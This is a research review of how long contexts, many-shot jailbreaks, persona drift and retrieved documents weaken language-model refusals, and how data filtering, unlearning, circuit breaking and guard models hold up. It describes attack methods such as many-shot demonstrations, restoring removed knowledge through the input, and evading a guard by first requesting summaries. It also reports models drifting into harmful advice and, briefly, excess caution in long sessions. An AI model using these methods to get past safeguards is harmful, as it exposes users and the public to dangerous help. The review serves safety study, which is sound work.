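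The apparent safety gain in GPT-4.1 nano came somewhat more from lost competence than from extra refusals. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting value. Over the same range, its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. Multiplying those two changes (0.5 × 0.60/0.95) gives 0.32, which accounts for the whole decline in the harmful-task score.

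Grok 4 Fast's results show why falling refusal rates need the same check. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse rose from about 20% to between 60% and 90%, but by then it could not complete harmless tasks either, so it could give little harmful help. A model that refused as rarely but kept its skills would be much more dangerous, and newer models keep more of their skills at these lengths.

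DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to real erosion, though this is a small effect in one model. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its score on harmful tasks rose a little while its performance on harmless ones stayed good. Hadeliya and colleagues think a slight fall in refusals could explain the rise.

The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1 nano did best with fiction and encyclopedia articles, less well with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Padding after the task worsened results more than padding before it, probably because it separated the instructions from the work.

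Refusal rates also don't measure when an agent refuses. Some agents made at least one tool call before refusing, and Hadeliya and colleagues report that these delayed refusals became relatively more common in long contexts, especially with Grok. An agent that gathers private data and then refuses to publish it has already done part of the harm. Checking individual actions could catch this, but checking only the final answer might count the refusal as a success.

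The study's random tokens are unlike real agent histories, which contain code and tool results. GPT-4.1 nano judged the refusals of three of the four models, including its own. Filters run by the companies hosting the models may also have caused some refusals. Because of these weaknesses, the direction of each change is more believable than its exact size.

### Drift in long conversations

A model's general character can change during a conversation even when nobody asks for anything harmful. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured a similar drift inside three newer open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

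They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to the character its developers trained.

Next, Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to their trained character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

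The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. This kind of drift therefore does not accumulate like the effect of demonstrations. It can appear quickly after a few emotional messages, or be absent from a long conversation if the user sticks to practical questions.

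It can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a character involved in insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift affects safety by assigning a model a role in one turn and making a harmful request in the next. The further the first response was from the trained character, the more often the model gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models that had stayed close to the trained character very rarely gave harmful answers. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the trained character but the demon's answers were more harmful. In a longer conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it missed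 clear signs of a suicidal crisis and encouraged the user's withdrawal from other people.

Lu and colleagues could prevent much of this by changing the activations while the model ran:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it. The developer sets τ, the lowest position allowed. If the position falls below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise the minimum is zero and the activations don't change. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability.

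These results are weak evidence about very long inputs. Fifteen turns of chat fill only a small part of a modern context window, the users were simulated, and none of the models was a frontier model or reasoned before answering. The results do suggest that a forecast should treat drift as a risk that depends on a conversation's subject, rather than extrapolate it from the number of tokens.

### What developers publish about long contexts

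Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes tests on conversations with several turns. It lists no test of many-shot attacks, and its long-context section covers programming ability. For two sensitive subjects, it gives these rates of acceptable behaviour:

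| Subject | Single risky request | Whole conversation | Whole conversation, with claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |

The first two columns are not directly comparable. In the conversation tests, another Claude model plays a user who follows a plan written by Anthropic's experts, and one bad response fails the whole conversation, so more turns mean more chances to fail. But with a 99.3% pass rate per response, the conversations would need about 73 independent turns for repeated chances alone to bring the pass rate down to 60%. The deliberate pressure and the different grading probably account for much of the rest. The 60% figure also has a margin of error of 14 points.

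Anthropic's reviewers also saw the problem in the transcripts. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Anthropic calls the model's ability to sustain its judgments over a long conversation "an area for improvement". The gain from the system prompt is encouraging because developers can add one without retraining the model, although customers who build their own products have to write their own. Long sessions may also make a model too cautious. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to the model's successor, covers "caution that builds up".

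OpenAI also tests its models in conversations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks over several turns and on mental-health conversations with simulated hostile users, as does its October update on two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). None of the Astra card's safety or robustness sections has many-shot attacks or context length in its title, though one covers fixed jailbreak prompts, which could include long ones.

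Outsiders have trouble filling this gap because commercial models run behind filters. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that many-shot prompts with 256 demonstrations never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before the model could answer, so the result is evidence only about the filters. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the blocked requests the model would have refused, so the safety burden share for such attacks is also unknown.

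## What retrieved documents do to refusals

A many-shot attack needs someone to write the demonstrations, but retrieved documents enter the context in ordinary use. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* and found that most became less safe with retrieval, even when the documents were harmless. A company therefore can't assume that searching only sources it trusts will make answers safer, even though it gives the model reliable text to work from.

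### Safe documents, unsafe answers

An and colleagues sent the models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. To find documents, they used BM25, a standard keyword search, which picked the five best matches from about 20 million passages of English Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to use only those passages. Llama Guard 2 then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers also checked the documents, and counted a set of five as unsafe if any of them contained a harmful answer to the question. These are the rates of unsafe answers for six of the models:

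| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents did more damage but made up only 5.3% of the sets, so about 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. The model gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

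Two models in the table, Gemma 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seem not to show the effect, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result comes from being safe. Gemma 7B was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text, so some of its refusals of harmful questions probably had nothing to do with safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the eleven models on those harmless questions and the lowest rate of unsafe answers when given documents, so a model can evidently be good at using documents without having weaker refusals.

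The 7.9% figure depends on the documents being safe, and the check on them was imperfect. Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on models' answers, not encyclopedia articles, and it often flagged harmless documents. An and colleagues therefore added Llama 3 70B as a second judge, counted a document as unsafe only if both models flagged it, and corrected the remaining false alarms by hand. These steps reduce false alarms but don't find harmful documents that the models missed, although the researchers read a sample of documents and thought the method worked well.

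Unsafe documents that the judges missed could explain the whole effect only if there were many of them. If truly safe documents left Llama 3 8B at 0.3% and missed ones had the same effect as the unsafe ones the judges found, about 24% of the "safe" sets would have to be unsafe to produce 7.9% ((7.9 − 0.3)/(31.5 − 0.3)). The judges would then have missed more than four times as many unsafe sets as they found, which seems unlikely for Wikipedia. A smaller number of misses could still account for part of the rise.

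### Why harmless text might weaken refusals

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a passage about how police track fleeing cars into advice for the driver. It also often added material from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training mostly covers questions the model answers from its own knowledge, whereas in retrieval its task is to summarize sources. They also suspect that once the model accepts that task, it gives the most helpful answer it can. They did not look inside the models to test this.

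Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested one part of the explanation by varying the documents' subject. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, with or without the address of a web page to fetch. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the subject of the request and 1.72 with a page on something else.

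Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. In one case, a page on emergency evacuation moved a model from refusing a request for a threat to complying fully. When Nawal and colleagues masked the words specific to the harmful subject, the model went back to refusing, although the page kept its cautionary tone. They attribute the effect to relevant pages activating what the model already knows about the subject. Many of the harmful details in the answers were absent from the pages, which fits both this explanation and the second pattern from An and colleagues.

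The order of events had a smaller effect. When the model fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and received the harmful request afterwards, the average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44. Pasting the same text into the prompt gave a score of 2.47. Acting on a harmful request, even just by opening a page, seems to make a later refusal somewhat less likely.

Pages opposing the harmful act raised the scores of three commercial models, GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by less than 0.1 points, compared with 0.45 for the open models. The scores of two Gemini models, also commercial, rose by 0.39 and 0.61.

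Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, studied agents that could decide whether to search. Access to Wikipedia search lowered refusals on one set of harmful requests from 96% to 68% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 96% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini. With Llama 3.2 3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds made the agent only slightly less safe than retrieving one, and roughly tripling the accuracy of the search did not reduce safety further.

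Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text changes how a model behaves. Nawal and colleagues' results count against this, because off-topic retrieved pages had almost no effect. The finding that one document causes most of the damage seems better supported. An and colleagues also saw a clear change with one document, although in their tests further documents continued to raise the rate of unsafe answers.

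### Documents with and without the answer

None of these experiments fully separates a document's subject from the information in it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the two in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using 346 harmful questions that each had an answer somewhere in Wikipedia. They chose the documents directly, so poor search results could not make a model look safe. Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with other articles on the same topic, and with random articles on harmless subjects. A second model checked that the other on-topic articles did not contain the answer.

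The table gives accuracy, meaning the share of responses that conveyed the specific harmful information in a reference answer:

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
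| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

For every model, having the answer in the context mattered far more than having text on the same topic. On-topic documents without the answer lowered accuracy for three of the five models and raised it only slightly for the other two.

Accuracy does not measure whether a response is harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured that separately, counting a response as unsafe if at least two of three guard models flagged it. The unsafe rates were generally lower than the accuracy figures. Some accurate responses were not flagged because they read like history or came with a note that they were for educational purposes. Every model's unsafe rate was also highest with the document containing the answer and lowest with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer.

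Qwen was the exception. On-topic documents clearly raised its rate of harmful responses but barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that most of the extra harmful material was not the specific information the question asked for. One response contained a correct statement that the documents lacked the details, followed by steps Qwen had generated itself. An and colleagues had described the same behaviour, but here it was clearly elevated in only one of the five models.

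Differences in the kinds of request tested may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. An and colleagues' examples include requests to write a guide or a speech, which a model can improvise from a few related facts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked mainly for particular facts, such as materials or methods. A model that complies with such a request still can't answer correctly if it doesn't know the fact and the documents don't contain it. On-topic documents may therefore be a greater risk for open-ended writing than for factual questions.

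Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models that were better at harmless questions gave fewer correct harmful answers when the documents contained those answers, a correlation of −0.70. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that more capable models may also have better safeguards. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about a fifth of the time if the two measures were unrelated. The models' accuracy on the harmless questions also ranged only from 82% to 92%. The result is therefore a poor basis for predicting that more capable models will be safer with retrieval.

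### Whether length alone weakens refusals

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that random documents did not make the models less safe, and they take this as evidence that long context alone does not cause unsafe behaviour. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that attack success depended mainly on input length and that harmless filler often worked as well as harmful examples.

The results differ partly because the prompts gave the models different instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer only from the documents. A model that follows this instruction has to decline a question about weapons when the documents are about gardening, even if it would otherwise answer. Many of the refusals in this condition did cite missing information instead of safety, so the experiment probably overstates how safe random text is. Kim and colleagues' prompts told the models to ignore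 the rules, which may have made random text look more dangerous than it is.

The inputs in the random condition were also much shorter. They had at most three documents of up to 12,000 characters each, or about 9,000 tokens in total, whereas Kim and colleagues saw the sharp rise near 128,000 tokens.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the harmful text that users supplied while keeping its meaning almost constant. This slightly lowered the rate of harmful responses for most models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma, because they became confused and asked the user to stop repeating the material. The rate rose considerably for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but only near the maximum input length.

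*LongSafety* (2025) cut 200 long inputs to various lengths, keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the safety issue. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

| Experiment | Amount of text | What the text was | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nawal and colleagues | One web page | Off-topic page | Almost none on average |
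| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Up to about 9,000 tokens | Random articles | Safest condition for all five models |
| *Understanding LLM Behavior* | Up to the input limit or beyond | Near-repetition of harmful text | Llama 2 and 3 less safe near the limit, little change in most others |
| *LongSafety* | Various cuts of texts over 8,000 words | Most relevant paragraphs | Steady decline in Llama 3.1, early drop in GPT-4o |
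| Kim and colleagues | Up to 128,000 tokens | Harmful or harmless examples | Sharp rise in attack success near 128,000 tokens in some models |
| *When Refusals Fail* | Up to 200,000 tokens, 800,000 for one model | Random tokens, prose or other tasks | Refusals rose in one model and fell in another |

Much of this fits an explanation already considered for Kim and colleagues' results, that models become unreliable near their maximum input length. Llama 2 and Llama 3 accepted only 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, so they weakened at lengths that newer models handle easily. However, open models in the Llama study were allowed to run past their limits, which may have caused some of the failures. Grok 4 Fast doesn't fit the pattern, since its refusals fell when the input filled at most a tenth of its window.

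The type of text matters too. In *LongSafety*, longer inputs also contained more material about the sensitive subject, so its results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. GPT-4o's early drop looks more like the effect of one relevant document than a gradual effect of length. The longest test, in *When Refusals Fail*, also shows no steady trend. GPT-4.1 nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its general ability kept declining.

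A typical search adds a few thousand tokens, and that much extra length alone is probably not a serious danger. Length may become a serious danger beyond about 100,000 tokens, or close to a model's limit, but the effect depends heavily on the model. A better test would add unrelated text in steps up to a million tokens, without telling the model to ignore the rules or rely only on the documents, and would check the model's competence at each step.

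### The same text as a document and as a demonstration

The experiments described so far show how documents affect responses to harmful requests, while the emergent misalignment study by Liu and colleagues concerns answers to ordinary questions. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about personal finance or extreme sports into the prompt and asked the model 64 questions on many subjects. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, and the model wrote the next one. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents.

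With finance advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The rate was higher after demonstrations in all ten sets of examples tested, by 11 to 44 percentage points. The average gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger or other sensitive subjects. Human reviewers, who did not know which condition an answer came from, found the same difference.

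Further tests traced the gap to whether the prompt presents the text as behaviour to continue. In a separate run, documents alone produced no misaligned answers, but adding an instruction to continue their style and attitude made 68% of answers misaligned. The same instruction had no such effect with harmless documents of similar length.

The result doesn't hold for every model. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap, 10.9% against zero for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition, but the screening test for those three had only 32 answers per condition and could have missed a true rate of several percent. Open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples.

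More demonstrations did not make the effect stronger, either. Gemini's rate for finance was about 40% with two to eight examples but 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The many-shot curves for harmful requests show the opposite trend. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could explain the drop.

Where the finance advice appeared affected Grok much more than Gemini. When both models were told to continue the earlier pattern, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the advice was in its own earlier messages and 1.0% of the time if it was in tool results. Gemini's rates were 52.4% and 44.8%. Agents usually receive search results as tool results, so training a model to treat tool results as less authoritative could protect it from this kind of influence.

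Liu and colleagues then tested actual retrieval. They built a collection in which half the documents gave harmful advice and retrieved eight for each question about finance or sports. Harmful documents made up 26% of the results for finance and 46% for sports. When the prompt presented the retrieved documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the finance questions and 2.6% of the sports questions. When the prompt asked the model to continue the behaviour shown in them, the rates rose to 18.8% for finance and 54.5% for sports. Misalignment on other subjects was weaker, and for finance the difference was not statistically significant.

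In Liu and colleagues' last experiment, text in the prompt that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time when there was no system message. When a system message described that text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four tests were misaligned. In a separate check, the model could still extract information from the text. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers don't claim that the message would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

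Safety instructions helped less in Yu and colleagues' experiments. On their second set of harmful requests, web search lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusals from 82% to 62%, and a reminder to consider ethics restored them to 79%. For Mistral 7B, search lowered refusals from 86% to 57%, and adding the reminder left them at 55%. The two defences address different problems, since Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to obey the documents, while Yu and colleagues try to get it to refuse the user.

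### What a larger store would change

A larger store doesn't increase the amount a model reads at once, so its main effect on safety is a higher chance that the search finds a document with the harmful answer. The accuracy figures from *RAG-Safety-Bench* allow a rough calculation. Let q be the probability that the search finds such a document, and assume that otherwise it finds documents on the same topic:

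rate of correct harmful answers = q × (rate with the answer) + (1 − q) × (rate with on-topic documents)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate is (4.3 + 37.0q)%, with q between 0 and 1. If q is 0.05, close to the share of unsafe document sets that An and colleagues found in Wikipedia, the rate is about 6%, roughly the same as with no documents. If a larger store raises q to 0.5, the rate is about 23%. For Ministral 3 8B, the rates at the same values of q are about 22% and 55%. No one has measured how q changes with the size of a store, and the calculation relies on a benchmark in which models were instructed to use only the documents.

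The formula also has a ceiling, because even if the search always succeeds, Llama 3.1 8B gives the correct harmful answer 41.3% of the time and Ministral 90.7%. A developer can lower that ceiling by training the model to refuse when the answer is in its context, and this holds however large the store becomes. A larger window does, however, let an attacker keep adding demonstrations.

The effect of merely relevant text should grow much less, because a store the size of Wikipedia already has something on most subjects and one document seems to cause most of the damage. Better searching also did not make Yu and colleagues' agent less safe. A larger store should not worsen a model's character either, as long as the prompt presents documents as evidence. Under that condition, Gemini rarely gave unsafe advice even when harmful documents made up a quarter to a half of the results.

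Planted instructions are an exception. A store that anyone can add to, such as the open web, will probably contain more of them as it grows. Gemini's results show how much damage an instruction to imitate harmful text can do.

These estimates come mostly from small open models and probably overstate the risk for the best commercial ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed in An and colleagues' tests, and three of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested moved by less than a tenth of a point. However, it is unclear how often a frontier model refuses in the most dangerous condition, when the harmful answer is already in its context. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Finding the harmful answer could make the most difference for a model whose developers removed the knowledge in training,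 since it would give almost no harmful answers without documents.

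## Knowledge removed in training and supplied again by search

If data filtering or unlearning succeeds, a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker, because a model that complies still lacks the knowledge to answer. Many-shot demonstrations of compliance don't help unless they include the missing facts, but a retrieved document can supply them.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the fullest public test of how well filtering training data holds up against retrieval. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For all but one, they filtered the text to remove biology knowledge that is fairly harmless itself but serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

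The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for about 6,000 terms that a language model extracted from relevant scientific papers. About 92% of documents pass this check, and a small classifier determines which of the rest to remove. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that fails the first check, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training.

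| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown together | WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Guessing would score 25%. Filtering lowered the model's score to about that level when the model could not compare the answer options. When the options were shown together, filtering removed only 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking strategies, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

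Milder filtering may achieve much less. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text from the training data of its open gpt-oss models and roughly halved several other biology datasets. After the researchers trained away its refusals, the larger gpt-oss model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This compares two different models and isn't a controlled experiment, but the result is unsurprising because a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents.

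Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models that had been trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found them still vulnerable to prompts containing a few harmful demonstrations. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

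### How hard it is to restore the knowledge by training

The main advantage of filtering is that fine-tuning does not easily reverse it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, including those behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the compute required would not stop many attackers. The difficulty of getting good data might, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

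Filtering also seems to become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text token by token instead of discarding whole documents, which slowed the largest models' learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also interrupted ordinary training with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

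Evidence from models trained on biological sequences is more mixed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on those proteins, and recovering that performance took more resources in larger models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple probe on the activations of Evo 2, which was trained on filtered data, predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model can apparently infer some of the missing knowledge from related data.

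All these experiments measure how hard it is to put knowledge back into the weights. A user who can put a document containing that knowledge into the input doesn't need to change the weights.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but usually less thorough. Some methods train the model to make the unwanted answers less probable. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's activations towards random directions when the unwanted subject comes up. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared five methods on WMDP. They also tried several jailbreaks, and wrote safe questions on closely related biology to measure collateral damage. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

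| Method | WMDP-Bio, asked directly | WMDP-Bio, most successful jailbreak | Safe questions on related biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

The models treated with RMU and SimNPO appear to have lost equal amounts of knowledge when tested with direct questions. The most successful jailbreak restored most of the SimNPO model's lost accuracy but almost none of the RMU model's. But RMU also removed most of the model's knowledge of related safe biology and lowered its general MMLU score from 60% to 40%. RMU did less damage to the other model tested, Zephyr 7B, whose accuracy on the safe questions fell from 98% to 47% and whose MMLU score barely changed.

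Besides jailbreaks, questions that require several steps of reasoning can recover the knowledge. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), they often recover more of it than direct questions do, which suggests that unlearning blocks direct recall of a fact but leaves related facts in place. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), however, an attempt to recover knowledge through the context failed on an unlearned model with 6 billion weights, although further training did restore it.

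### Putting the knowledge back through the input

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not be enough. The best it could achieve is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted material. But a user can put that material in the context, and the model can then use it. Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed knowledge. With a suitable prompt, they expect that

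M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

They call this "ununlearning". Because the argument assumes perfect ignorance, it applies equally to data filtering.

The user may not even need the removed text. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model from which the concept of tigers has been removed, but not the concepts of cats, size and stripes. A user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes as well, but then the model would lose its knowledge of zebras. Similarly, dangerous knowledge often depends on ordinary science that a useful model has to keep. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

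*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest version of its argument the following year. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP collection. The filtered models scored close to chance on their own, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the input. The unfiltered model may have kept a small lead because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

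This was an easy test of retrieval. The search was effectively perfect, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially from the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can report a fact from a text it is given, but doesn't show that it can plan a difficult project from technical papers. A filtered model might lack the background to understand such papers, though a long context could supply that too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as future work a comparison of ignorant and knowledgeable models with search on complex real tasks.

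Models with even less knowledge also seem able to use the documents they are given. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they would learn few facts and rely on documents instead. A Llama model with 3 billion weights trained this way answered 3.8% of factual questions from memory, compared with 40.3% for the same design trained on ordinary text. When given a passage, the knowledgeless models could still answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than the ordinary models' did. A company that wants a reliable document assistant would welcome this result.

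### Blocking the use of a supplied document

Circuit breaking can stop a model from using harmful text in its input. The developer trains small additions to several layers of the network so that activations stay the same on harmless text but point in a direction unrelated to the original one on harmful text. This change in direction scrambles the model's processing of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also did better than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 worked questions and answers.

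Circuit breaking disrupts a model's thinking about a subject wherever the facts come from, whereas filtering removes the facts. Some unlearning methods accidentally have an effect similar to circuit breaking. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) finds it an unwanted side effect that models become less able to use forgotten knowledge when it appears in their context. This is a problem if the developer unlearned a private or copyrighted text that a user may legitimately supply, but useful if the subject is biological weapons.

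Fine-tuning quickly removes circuit breaking. In *Deep Ignorance*, even training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to remove it, but the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on biology papers and then supplied the abstract. A company can prevent such fine-tuning on a model it hosts, but not on one that anyone can download. As of August 2026, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, no known defence against added search tools survived tampering.

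### Material that is hard to find

Filtering still helps if a search usually fails to find the dangerous material. Let q again be the probability that the search finds a document with the answer, and suppose that filtered and unfiltered models do equally well once they have it. Then

advantage of filtering = (1 − q) × advantage without search

The strictest filter lowered the score on separately scored answers by 11.9 percentage points. Filtering would keep 11.3 points of that reduction if q were 0.05, 6 points if q were 0.5, and about 1 point if q were 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative because the experiments with and without abstracts used different questions.

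O'Brien and colleagues add that when a search tool can find the answer, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing if the answer is a sentence on one page, but less so if the information is spread over dozens of papers that a novice could not find or understand.

For that reason, better reasoning over long documents probably weakens this protection more than any other. A million-token window can hold several textbooks, and a capable model could combine facts that no single document puts together. The user in *UnUnlearning* similarly rebuilds the concept of a tiger from its parts. The relevant probability is then the chance of finding all the necessary facts, which may be much higher than the chance of finding one document with the whole answer.

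Filtering training data should hold up better when a retrieved page only prompts the model to add details it learned in training, as seems to have happened in many of the answers Nawal and colleagues collected. A model that never learned the harmful details could not add them.

### Filtering the search results

A developer can also check documents before they reach the model. Nawal and colleagues ran the guard model Llama Guard 3 on the pages in their collection. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly supported a harmful act, and let through 75% of all pages. Many of these are ordinary web pages that become dangerous only when combined with a particular request.

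The guard model did much better when it was shown the request and the page together, catching 86.1% of harmful pairs and wrongly flagging none of 488 harmless ones. But when a neutral instruction to summarize the same pages replaced the harmful request, the guard caught only 35.0%. It was responding mostly to the request, so an attacker could hide their purpose by asking for summaries first.

Shortening the pages did not remove the need to filter them. Summaries still raised the average harmfulness score by 0.58 points compared with no page, and passages chosen by keyword search raised it by 0.88 points, about as much as full pages did.

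Better reasoning over long documents also weakens page-by-page filtering, because a model can assemble a harmful answer from pages that are each harmless. To prevent this, a filter would have to assess all the retrieved text together against the user's likely purpose, which is harder than labelling a single page.

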